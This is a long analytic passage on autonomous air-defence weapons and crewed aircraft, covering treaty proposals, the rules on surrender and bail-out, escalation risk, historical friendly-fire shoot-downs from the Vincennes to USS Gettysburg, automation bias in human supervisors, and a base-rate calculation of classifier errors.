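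The ICRC's remaining limits would give a pilot some protection. It wants autonomous weapons to operate only where there are no civilians, and only when supervised by someone who can step in and switch them off. A supervised battery in closed wartime airspace could meet these conditions, but one on a peacetime border with airliners on its radar could not. An uncrewed fighter that had lost contact with its operators would at least need a mechanism to disable its weapons.

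The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes treaty language that would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose description of a target represents a person. Read literally, the first phrase might cover a missile battery that fires at approaching crewed jets, since each jet has a pilot inside. The 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines uses almost the same words, and its negotiators added a sentence to keep some anti-vehicle mines outside the ban. The ICRC's draft clause has no similar sentence for aircraft. Its list of permitted targets makes clear that the clause is not meant to cover attacks on them, but governments would be wise to add such a sentence to avoid a later dispute.

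### What the weapon is built to recognise

The idea that a weapon has a built-in description of its target owes much to Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons. Its paper *Target profiles* (2020) defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a weapon applies force. A common type of anti-personnel mine explodes under a weight of more than 10 kg, while an anti-vehicle mine might need more than 150 kg. Commanders have to consider everything that fits the profile, including people and vehicles they don't want to hit, such as a child who steps on the first mine or a school bus that drives over the second.

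Governments banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 but not anti-vehicle mines, even though an anti-vehicle mine can also kill the driver. This is a precedent for regulating a weapon by what triggers it rather than by who it kills.

Article 36 wants to prohibit profiles that represent people because weapons that use them reduce a human being to a few measurements, such as a heat shape, and kill whoever matches. For a fighter jet, the measurements describe a machine. Article 36 distinguishes its objection to profiles of people from an objection to every weapon that harms people, and one of its speakers said on its podcast that this part of its proposal does not address vehicles and buildings with people inside. The international coalition Stop Killer Robots takes the same position. Its *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021) accepts that vehicles may contain people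 but would not necessarily ban weapons that target vehicles, provided that humans keep meaningful control.

Under this approach, an autonomous gun that recognised and shot a pilot walking to the aircraft would be illegal, but an autonomous air-defence battery that shot down the same pilot a few minutes later could be legal. One practical reason for the difference is that a person walking across an airfield may be a mechanic or a medic, while anyone flying an enemy fighter is almost certainly taking part in the war. The ICRC also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire weapons that recognise people. They have much less use for missiles that recognise fighter aircraft.

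These reasons concern mistakes and misuse. They don't rebut the dignity argument, that someone should deliberate over every death, because it applies to the pilot equally in both places. In *Targeting people* (2019), Article 36 criticises attempts to limit regulation to weapons aimed at people. A German army paper had proposed this limit, expressly leaving out weapons intended mainly for use against objects such as tanks, ships and aerial vehicles. Article 36 replied that many of the moral objections apply equally to these weapons, although limited circumstances, which it did not define, might justify using them.

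The distinction also affects what counts as a precedent. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president warned that the world was close to letting machines target humans. Experts cited by Al-Monitor (2026) said there was still no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon targeting people directly. A battery in automatic mode that shot down a crewed jet would not have counted as such a case, because its target was an aircraft.

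### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

By December 2025 the convention's expert group had a working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It would prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, but it would not ban targeting people. Under the draft, governments should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", limit the types of target and the number of engagements, and restrict the weapons to "military objects". The ICRC complained in its August working paper that a later draft still lacked a ban on targeting people, and that the drafters had removed an earlier restriction to military objectives by nature. Neither the ban nor the restriction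 would have made much difference to a fighter crew, since their aircraft is a military object by nature and a profile of it does not represent a person.

The group agreed on a final report in the early hours of September 5, 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it, and the final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability or ethical considerations. Losing the ethical wording matters more for pilots than for civilians, whom the law already protects from direct attack. Under the December draft, people assessing a weapon's use were to give "due regard" to ethics, which would at least have given governments a reason to discuss whether a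 lawful attack on a crew needs a human decision.

The reference to human judgement may not require much. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility on this point in the non-binding text. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that the wording sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon. On that interpretation, a commander could satisfy the wording by setting careful limits on the battery and leaving each shot to the software.

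The convention's review conference, which had to decide what to do with the report, ended on November 21, 2026, with an agreement to spend two years developing an international instrument. The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity.

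The conference therefore left governments two more years to argue about which targets a machine may select. Meanwhile, aircrew have to rely on older rules that apply to every weapon.

### Surrender, parachutes and medical flights

The most detailed of these rules are in Additional Protocol I. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. It still accepts some of the same duties, including the duty to spare crew who bail out. All three duties in the table exist because there are people on board.

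| Situation | What the attacker must do | What a machine would have to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender (Article 41) | Hold fire once the crew clearly show that they are surrendering, unless they commit a hostile act or try to escape | A radio message or other signal, which aircraft it came from, and whether that aircraft is following instructions |
| Bail-out (Article 42) | Spare anyone parachuting from an aircraft in distress | An ejection, then a small object descending slowly under a canopy |
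| Medical flight (Articles 24 to 31) | Respect the aircraft, on terms that depend on where it is and what the two sides have agreed | A protective emblem, a flashing blue light, a special radio message or transponder code, or a match with a notified flight plan |

Soldiers on the ground can surrender by dropping their weapons and raising their hands, although the ICRC notes that no single signal of surrender is legally agreed, since some governments understand a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. Aircrew have fewer options. A 1976 US Air Force pamphlet on the laws of war observed that surrender in air combat was rare, and that pilots often pursued a disabled aircraft until it was destroyed because they could neither verify its condition nor enforce a surrender. A manual on air and missile warfare that legal experts produced at Harvard in 2009 advises crews to announce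 their surrender on a common radio channel, such as a distress frequency. Under the manual, the other side may prescribe a reasonable procedure for surrender, and a crew may sometimes have to bail out to make their intention clear.

Software can now recognise such a message in speech. It would also have to identify which aircraft sent it, perhaps from the direction of the transmission, and check that this aircraft was slowing down and flying the heading it had been given. A crew with a broken radio could signal only by the way they flew, for example by lowering their landing gear. The law forbids pretending to surrender in order to attack, but an attacker could still imitate these signals, so a commander would have to decide in advance how close the battery should let such an aircraft come. A ground battery cannot escort an aircraft to an airfield, so it would need a fighter or a person on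 the radio to complete the surrender.

Some crews who want to surrender will deliberately fly in ways that look dangerous. In August 2023 the Russian pilot Maksim Kuzminov flew an Mi-8 military helicopter into Ukraine after making arrangements with Ukrainian military intelligence. He said he flew very low and kept radio silence, which would have hidden him from his own side. A battery in automatic mode could easily have classified the helicopter as an attacker. To prevent that, someone who knew about the arrangement would have had to switch the battery off or enter an exception for that helicopter, and few people can know about a planned defection.

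During the Battle of Britain, Hugh Dowding, the head of RAF Fighter Command, thought that German airmen who bailed out over England deserved immunity because they were about to become prisoners. He thought German pilots could lawfully shoot British airmen who bailed out there, because they might be flying again the next day. Article 42 of Additional Protocol I protects airmen who bail out whether they will land in friendly or enemy territory, but it does not protect paratroopers.

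A pilot under a parachute is a small object that descends at roughly six metres per second. The missile battery that hit the jet would probably not fire at it, but a gun designed to destroy small, slow drones might. The gun's software would therefore need to recognise parachutists and hold fire. It could hold fire on all of them, including paratroopers, so that it would not have to tell paratroopers from aircrew. A person would then make any decision to shoot at paratroopers.

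If a battery fires two missiles at the jet, the second may arrive as the crew are leaving. Article 42 protects the crew but not the aircraft, so the second explosion is not necessarily unlawful. But if the radar shows that the jet is breaking up, firing a third missile would achieve little and could kill the survivors.

**Medical flights.** A medical aircraft's protection depends on where it flies. Over territory its own side controls, it is protected without any agreement with the enemy, although the protocol advises notifying the enemy of flights within range of its missiles. Where the two armies are in contact, the aircraft is fully protected only if they have agreed on the flight. Without an agreement it flies at its own risk, but the enemy must respect it after recognising it as a medical aircraft. If it strays over enemy territory, the enemy must make reasonable efforts to order it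 to land, and give it time to comply, before attacking.

A battery's radar cannot detect a painted red cross or a blue light. The battery would need a camera, which may not work through cloud or at long range, or else a transponder code or a list of agreed flights. A list is probably the most reliable, but someone has to keep it current and get it to every battery, including any that have lost contact with headquarters. Ordering the aircraft to land is also difficult, because the battery must be able to speak to the crew and wait.

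Article 36 objects to relying on machines to recognise protected objects. It argues that the law presumes an object is civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, whereas a weapon that spares only what it recognises leaves ambulances and civilians to identify themselves. It also worries that commanders would use such weapons in places they would otherwise consider too risky. It is less concerned about a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because the setting is controlled and protected objects can appear in few ways. Air defence is generally closer to this case than to a street full of vehicles, provided that the recognition software is an extra precaution and not the commander's reason for switching on automatic mode.

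Human operators often have the same radar picture as a machine, but if there is time they can also listen for a distress call, telephone another headquarters or ask a fighter pilot to take a look.

### Whether killing a crew makes war more likely

In peacetime, a crew on board may also affect how a government responds when its aircraft is shot down. Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). Separate groups of players with national security experience faced similar crises in which an adversary shot down either a crewed aircraft or a drone. Players who lost a crewed aircraft tended to retaliate more forcefully than those who lost a drone.

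The scenarios were otherwise alike, so the crew is a plausible explanation for the difference. The players' discussions also showed how they reasoned. But players in a group influence one another, so each game provides only one largely independent result, and even a few games require many people. Players also know that nobody will die if they order a strike.

In June 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whether it had been in Iranian airspace. President Trump prepared to strike Iranian targets but called off the attack, saying he had learned that it might kill 150 people, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". He had already told reporters that having someone on board would have made a big difference. An Iranian commander said that his forces could also have shot down a crewed American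 aircraft flying nearby but had chosen not to. If his account is true, both sides treated a crew as a reason for caution.

Trump may have had other reasons to avoid a war, and nobody can know what he would have done if Iran had killed a crew. The death of a crew puts pressure on a government to respond, but leaders do not always retaliate. In April 1969 North Korea shot down an American EC-121 reconnaissance aircraft and killed all 31 people on board. President Nixon considered a military response but decided against it.

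The risk of escalation is still a strong reason to treat crewed aircraft differently in peacetime. If a battery automatically destroys a drone that has crossed the border, the two governments will probably have time to argue about it, but if it destroys an aircraft with thirty people on board, it may force leaders who did not know the aircraft was there to choose between war and humiliation. Radar cannot detect a crew, so a government that wants to avoid this has to keep a person in charge of any shot at an aircraft that might be crewed.

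The argument is much weaker in open war. Russia and Ukraine have shot down many of each other's crewed aircraft since February 2022, and neither could respond to another loss by going to war, because they were already fighting. Their commanders expect to lose aircrew as well as soldiers on the ground. A downed crew can still lead to a dangerous rescue mission or give the enemy prisoners to display, but these are ordinary events in war. Someone who opposes automatic fire at crewed jets in wartime therefore needs a different argument, such as one based on dignity or the risk of mistakes.

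The danger of escalation remains when countries outside the war fly nearby. In September 2022 a Russian fighter released a missile near a British RC-135 surveillance aircraft over the Black Sea. Russia blamed a technical malfunction, but the BBC later reported that the pilot had mistaken an ambiguous instruction for permission to fire, and that the missile had missed. The British aircraft can carry up to 30 people, and their deaths could have drawn a NATO country into the war. Identifying an aircraft's country is the most important check for an automatic battery in such a place, since both enemy and outside aircraft may have crews.

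## What mistaken shoot-downs show about machines and the people supervising them

Armed forces shot down the wrong aircraft long before software helped them identify targets. In the best-documented cases since 1988, people and machines usually both contributed. Either software mislabeled an aircraft and people accepted the label, or people misread the evidence. These cases matter to Trsek's argument because he would let a machine decide to shoot only if it identifies aircraft at least as well as people do. They matter just as much to anyone who wants a person to approve each shot, since that person is supposed to notice what the software has missed.

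| Case | The first mistake | What people then did | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian airliner, Persian Gulf, July 1988 | The crew of USS Vincennes took it for a fighter | The captain ordered the shot | 290 dead |
| Two US Black Hawk helicopters, Iraq, April 1994 | Two US fighter pilots took them for Iraqi helicopters | The pilots fired after a visual check | 26 dead |
| US A-6, Pacific, June 1996 | A Japanese ship's Phalanx tracked the aircraft instead of its towed target | An officer had given the order to fire too early | Aircraft lost, crew of two survived |
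| British Tornado, Kuwait, March 2003 | A Patriot computer classified it as a missile | The crew launched | 2 dead |
| US F/A-18, Iraq, April 2003 | Patriot batteries reported a missile | A command centre accepted the report | 1 dead |
| US F/A-18, Red Sea, December 2024 | The crew of USS Gettysburg, with faulty equipment, took it for a cruise missile | The captain decided to fire | Aircraft lost, crew of two survived |
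| Three US F-15Es, Kuwait, March 2026 | Reportedly, a Kuwaiti fighter pilot took them for enemies | The pilot reportedly fired three missiles | Three aircraft lost, crew of six survived |

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how a computer's mistake led to two deaths. Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq and had just begun to descend. A US Army Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, and displayed it as coming straight at the battery. The crew interrogated the aircraft with IFF (identification friend or foe), received no reply and launched a missile, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

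The RAF's board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, and several were decisions people had made well before that night. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a jet descending towards its base. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Planners had also written the return route without considering where the Patriot batteries were.

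The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not display. The battery could have checked for a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used over Iraq, but it did not have those codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and the battery's crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that with a fuller picture of the airspace, the battery's crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

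A person decided to fire at the Tornado, so the weapon had a human in the loop. But the computer had already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for classifying the track. When the crew checked IFF, they repeated part of the computer's test and learned almost nothing new. They had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to FlightGlobal, they were also monitoring up to 50 tracks. The board concluded that if they had delayed, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified the track.

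Delaying the shot protects a friendly jet at little risk, but it could have killed the Patriot crew if the track had been a missile. US investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board did not dispute that the crew followed the rules, but it thought the rules were too weak to stop a Patriot battery from mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile and firing on it.

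On April 2, less than two weeks later, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. US Central Command's summary, as described in a news story in the AI Incident Database, attributes mistakes to two levels of command. A battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the air defence headquarters, which also classified its track as a missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that two batteries reported an incoming missile, and that the summary does not explain why they were wrong. The second report may have looked like confirmation to the headquarters, but two batteries with the same radar and software can easily make the same mistake.

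Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped draft the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, gives a more troubling account in his book *Army of None* (2018). He writes that interference between Patriot radars probably created a false missile track, and that headquarters told the battery to ready its launchers but did not order it to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired at the supposed missile once the launchers were ready. If this is right, the people in charge caused the launch while they thought they could still decide whether to fire.

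Between these two incidents, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter, and the fighter's pilot bombed the radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The pilot had misidentified the battery.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three cases. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the Patriots had been operating with too much autonomy and that their crews should have played a greater part in choosing targets. The board also criticised poor identification systems and the lack of any way to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as saying that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise". The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

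Giving the crews a larger role would have helped only if they had kept the skills it required. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had spent 12 years training Patriot control officers to focus mainly on ballistic missiles, and their ability to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied" as a result. An officer trained this way would be a weak check on a computer that mistook an aircraft for a missile.

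### The Phalanx that hit the wrong end of the cable

The 1996 accident involved a much simpler machine and happened during an exercise in the Pacific. A US Navy A-6 was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri to practise on. The ship's Phalanx gun locked on to the aircraft instead of the target and shot it down. Both crew members ejected, and the ship rescued them.

Because Phalanx does not check IFF, the A-6's safety depended on the ship's crew. The investigation found that a gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before the A-6 had left its engagement area. The gun worked as designed, engaging an object that met its conditions. The officer had misjudged where those conditions applied, and in the next few seconds the gun acted much faster than anyone who could have stopped it.

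Advance authorisation makes this kind of mistake possible. A commander can understand exactly how a weapon chooses targets and still be wrong about what will be in front of it when it is active. This error is easier to prevent than a weapon misidentifying a target, since a ship can require the towing pilot to report that the aircraft is clear before anyone switches on the gun.

### People who got it wrong themselves

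On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas airport, which both civilian and military aircraft used. Members of the crew came to believe that the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian transponder code. About seven minutes after the airliner took off, the Vincennes fired two missiles at it and killed all 290 people on board.

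The Navy's investigators attributed the misreading largely to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack, which led them to fit new information to what they already believed. According to a later explanation, the system's design was also partly to blame. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a distant American aircraft that was descending, so an officer who asked about the old number may have received accurate information about the wrong aircraft. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate nearby, concluded that the airliner was not a threat.

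Supporters of machine decisions can reasonably cite the Vincennes, because a program that compared the airliner's height with its height ten seconds earlier would have shown that it was not diving. But a program that treated any unidentified aircraft from Bandar Abbas as hostile if it approached the ship and did not answer radio warnings might have fired anyway. The Vincennes had warned the airliner several times without getting an answer, and the airliner's crew probably did not realise the warnings were meant for them.

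On April 14, 1994, US pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawks over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Unlike a typical missile crew, the pilots had flown past their targets in daylight to identify them by eye. The Black Hawks were carrying external fuel tanks on stub wings, which made them look more like the Soviet-built Hind helicopters that Iraq flew, and the pilots reported two Hinds. They had checked IFF first, but the helicopters were transmitting the code for a different area. Controllers in an American radar aircraft had earlier tracked the Black Hawks as friendly but didn't warn the pilots.

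Visual identification is supposed to be the backup when the electronics fail, and it is the most natural role for a person in an engagement. Here it failed for much the same reason the electronics did in 2003. The pilots believed no friendly helicopters were in the area, compared what they saw with the shapes they had learned, and accepted an imperfect match.

### The losses over Kuwait and Hormuz

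On March 2, 2026, the third day of the war between the United States and Iran, "Kuwaiti air defenses" mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). The next day, people familiar with the case said that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. They said surface-to-air fire was no longer the leading theory, though many people had taken "air defenses" to mean a missile battery.

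*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (Rogoway, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti jet fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace. Rogoway could not independently confirm the report, but thought it fit the damage to one of the F-15Es and the survival of all six crew members. If the missiles were heat-seeking, the crews may have had no warning before the first one exploded.

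A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the incident was "perplexing". A pilot on an air defence mission should query the other aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and, without a friendly reply, go and look at the aircraft. An F-15E is hard to confuse with anything Iran flies. It is unclear whether the American jets had IFF switched on, but the former pilot said that even an aircraft that didn't reply would have to show hostile intent before anyone could fire on it. The day before, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait, and Kuwaiti forces were tense.

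Kuwait and the United States have not published final findings. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), which listed American losses up to early October, still relied on Central Command's statement from March. According to that list, friendly fire destroyed three F-15Es during the war and Iran destroyed one.

Another American jet was lost on December 4, 2026, when an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) quotes a preliminary assessment that this happened after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The pilot is in good condition, and a full investigation is under way. Central Command did not clarify whether anything had hit the jet, according to Newsday's *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'*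 (2026). The command also has not explained how the other aircraft identified its target, so it is too early to count the case for or against machines.

These recent cases share a setting in which fighters now spend much of their time hunting drones, which brings them close to what everyone else is shooting at. An unnamed American official, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026), said that this makes it "hard to tell what's what" and that near friendly-fire incidents were common in the strait. A battery allowed to fire at drones but not at jets would have the same difficulty telling them apart.

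### USS Gettysburg

The loss of an F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024 is the most useful case for judging human supervision of a modern system, because investigators examined both the equipment and the people. The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman's group. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had just fired drones and cruise missiles at the group in response to American air strikes. Late that night, the Gettysburg fired missiles at two American jets returning to land on the carrier.

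The first crew watched the missile climb and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it struck. The second crew tried to outrun the missile fired at them, and it passed one or two plane lengths behind them before exploding in the water. The cruiser also targeted a third American jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

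Several sources of information had failed by then. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been out for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated faults in the ship's IFF in the preceding weeks, and a radar aircraft overhead whose radar was also having problems. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements.

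The people on watch did not know that IFF was not working. An aircraft that fails to reply is at least suspicious when IFF works, but during an outage every friendly aircraft fails to reply, so the lack of a reply doesn't help identify an aircraft as hostile. The watch team also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. They labelled the returning jets as unknown and then took them for Houthi cruise missiles.

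Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and was wrong given all the information available to him, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also found that people throughout the chain of command had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology and had failed to spot warning signs or speak up. Task & Purpose reports that physiological and psychological factors may have made it harder for the watch team to understand what was happening.

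People were slow to correct the mistake once they had reason to suspect it. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Miller's defence of supervised weapons depends on people having the power to intervene, and they had it throughout that time. The missiles had taken much less than five minutes to reach the jets.

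The Navy's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. The summary leaves out the IFF fault, but a Navy officer told reporters, including TWZ, that the problem of making IFF work with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" and had turned up "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

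Trsek conceded that an error in code could spread to every machine that runs it, and the Navy found a similar fault in its IFF software. Engineers can correct such an error on every ship, which is harder to do with a watch team's habits. But the fault had existed on other ships before the shooting, and correcting it became urgent only after a jet was lost.

An automatic system with the same inputs probably would not have done better than this captain. A program that received no IFF reply and no position over the data link would have had the same reasons to treat the jets as hostile. It also would not have become suspicious, as somebody on the ship could have, when three supposed cruise missiles lined up to land on the carrier. The captain failed because he had little reliable information that the machine lacked, and he did not use what he had.

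### Why supervisors often cannot judge

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, the international relations scholars Bode and Watts (2021) looked for a pattern behind such failures. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems from around the world, then studied in detail how people had worked with four systems that shot down the wrong aircraft: the Vincennes's Aegis, the Patriots of 2003, and the missile systems that destroyed a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014 and a Ukrainian one near Tehran in 2020.

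They conclude that as designers gave the machines more tasks, operators went from actively controlling the weapon to passively supervising it, in roles that are "minimal but impossibly complex". On most days the operator has little to do except watch. When something goes wrong, the operator has seconds to work out what result the computer has reached, why, and whether it is right. People are bad at this partly because they get so little practice. The Army's complaint about its Patriot officers fits this description.

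Bode and Watts therefore want international law to require three conditions for meaningful human control. Operators must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses; they must understand the situation around them; and they must be able to question the machine's choice, instead of trusting it too much, and to stop the attack. The crew that shot down the Tornado fell well short on all three. Nobody had trained them to identify false alarms, they could not see the wider picture of the airspace, and their doctrine was to trust the system and fire early.

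The study calls training necessary but "not a panacea". This matters because armed forces usually respond to a mistaken shoot-down by promising more training. If an operator has only four seconds to decide, better training does not lengthen that time.

Bode and Watts go further, arguing that decades of using these systems have quietly lowered the standard of human control that governments consider acceptable. Their evidence for this is weaker. They chose four cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can show how supervision fails but not how often. People also contributed more than automation to some of the failures. Iran's own investigators found that the crew near Tehran had not realigned their system after moving it, which made the airliner appear to come from the wrong direction, and that the operator fired without reaching his commanders. Automation did not cause that mistake,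 though a more automatic system with the same misalignment might also have fired.

### An experiment on trust in AI advice

Accident reports describe people who trusted a machine too much but leave out those who trusted one rightly, because no accident followed. An experiment can include both groups. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a 2024 paper by Michael Horowitz and the researcher Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

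Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how they described the adviser, for instance as thoroughly tested or still undergoing testing. They were looking for automation bias, the tendency to wrongly accept a machine's advice, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to wrongly reject it.

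How people reacted to the machine's advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Those who knew least were slightly averse to the advice. People with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Reactions also depended on how difficult the picture was, how confident people were in their own skill and how the adviser was described.

A short introductory course on AI could therefore make an operator worse at supervising it, if it moves the operator from ignorance to a little knowledge. This suggestion still needs testing, because Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and did not teach anyone. Their participants were also members of the public who had never defended a ship and whose mistakes could not kill anyone. A missile crew has far more practice, but works with radar tracks under the threat of attack and within a hierarchy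 that may punish hesitation. The experiment is good evidence that trust in a machine varies from person to person for reasons unrelated to the machine's accuracy but, despite its size, it does not measure how often a Patriot crew would accept a wrong label.

### How an accurate classifier can be wrong half the time

When hostile aircraft are rare, even a very accurate machine can be wrong about many of the aircraft it labels hostile. In a hypothetical example, a radar network tracks 10,000 aircraft over some weeks, and only 10 are hostile. Its classifier finds all 10 but also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other 9,990, or about 10 aircraft. About half of its hostile labels are therefore wrong.

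The general rule is

P(hostile given the label) = (h × d) / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

where h is the share of tracks that are hostile, d is the share of hostile tracks that the classifier detects, and f is the share of other tracks that it wrongly flags. In the example h is 0.001, d is 1 and f is 0.001, so the result is almost exactly one half.

| Illustrative case, 10,000 tracks | Hostile tracks | Wrongly flagged | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share of labels that are wrong |
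|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few enemies | 10 | 0.1% | 10 | about 10 | 50% |
| Few enemies, classifier ten times better | 10 | 0.01% | 10 | about 1 | 9% |
| Mass raid | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | under 1% |

The same classifier's hostile labels are wrong half the time in the first row and right more than 99 percent of the time in the third. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 99.9 percent accurate in both cases. For 99 percent of its hostile labels to be correct when only 10 tracks are hostile, it could mislabel no more than about one friendly track in 100,000.

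Iraq in 2003 resembled the first row. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main phase of the war, while the Patriots engaged about nine Iraqi missiles. Crews trained for a heavy missile attack, in which trusting the label is sensible, were defending against very few missiles while many friendly aircraft flew overhead.

This supports switching to automatic mode during a mass raid and switching it off afterwards, roughly in line with air defence doctrine. But defenders also send up their own fighters during a raid. On the night of the Gettysburg's mistake, commanders had reassigned jets from the strike on Yemen to defend against the Houthi response. The classifier will also misidentify some friendly aircraft more often than others. The Tornado, White's F/A-18 and the Gettysburg's targets were all on their way home, and two of the three had begun to approach a base or carrier.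 An aircraft returning to the base or ship that a battery is defending flies much like one attacking it, so the risk to its crew can be far higher than the average rate.

A human check could greatly improve the results in the first row. Suppose an operator catches nine of every ten wrong labels and wrongly rejects one correct label in twenty. About one friendly aircraft would then remain in danger instead of 10, but the operator would also let through an average of one hostile aircraft for every two such sets of tracks. The check works only if the operator has another way to identify the aircraft, such as a radio call, a flight plan or another aircraft's camera. An operator who relies on the same display and the same missing IFF reply will mostly make the same errors as the machine, so the check will add little protection.

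### What nobody has counted

Investigators report on wrong engagements but rarely on correct ones, and without both, nobody can calculate how often a system or a person is right. The 2003 Iraq war is a partial exception, because the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 percent of Patriot's engagements, a rate it called unacceptable. That rate matches two friendly jets out of eleven engagements, if the other nine were the Iraqi missiles that Fox News reported.

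The Patriots shot down two friendly jets in 11 engagements, killing three people. Even if those engagements were a random sample, which they were not, there are so few that the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 2 and 52 percent. The choice of denominator matters even more. Two shoot-downs in 11 engagements is alarming, while two in about 41,000 sorties sounds almost safe, though many of those sorties never came near a battery. The rate per engagement is more useful to an officer deciding whether to believe a hostile label, and the rate per sortie is more useful to a pilot wondering about the chances of getting home.

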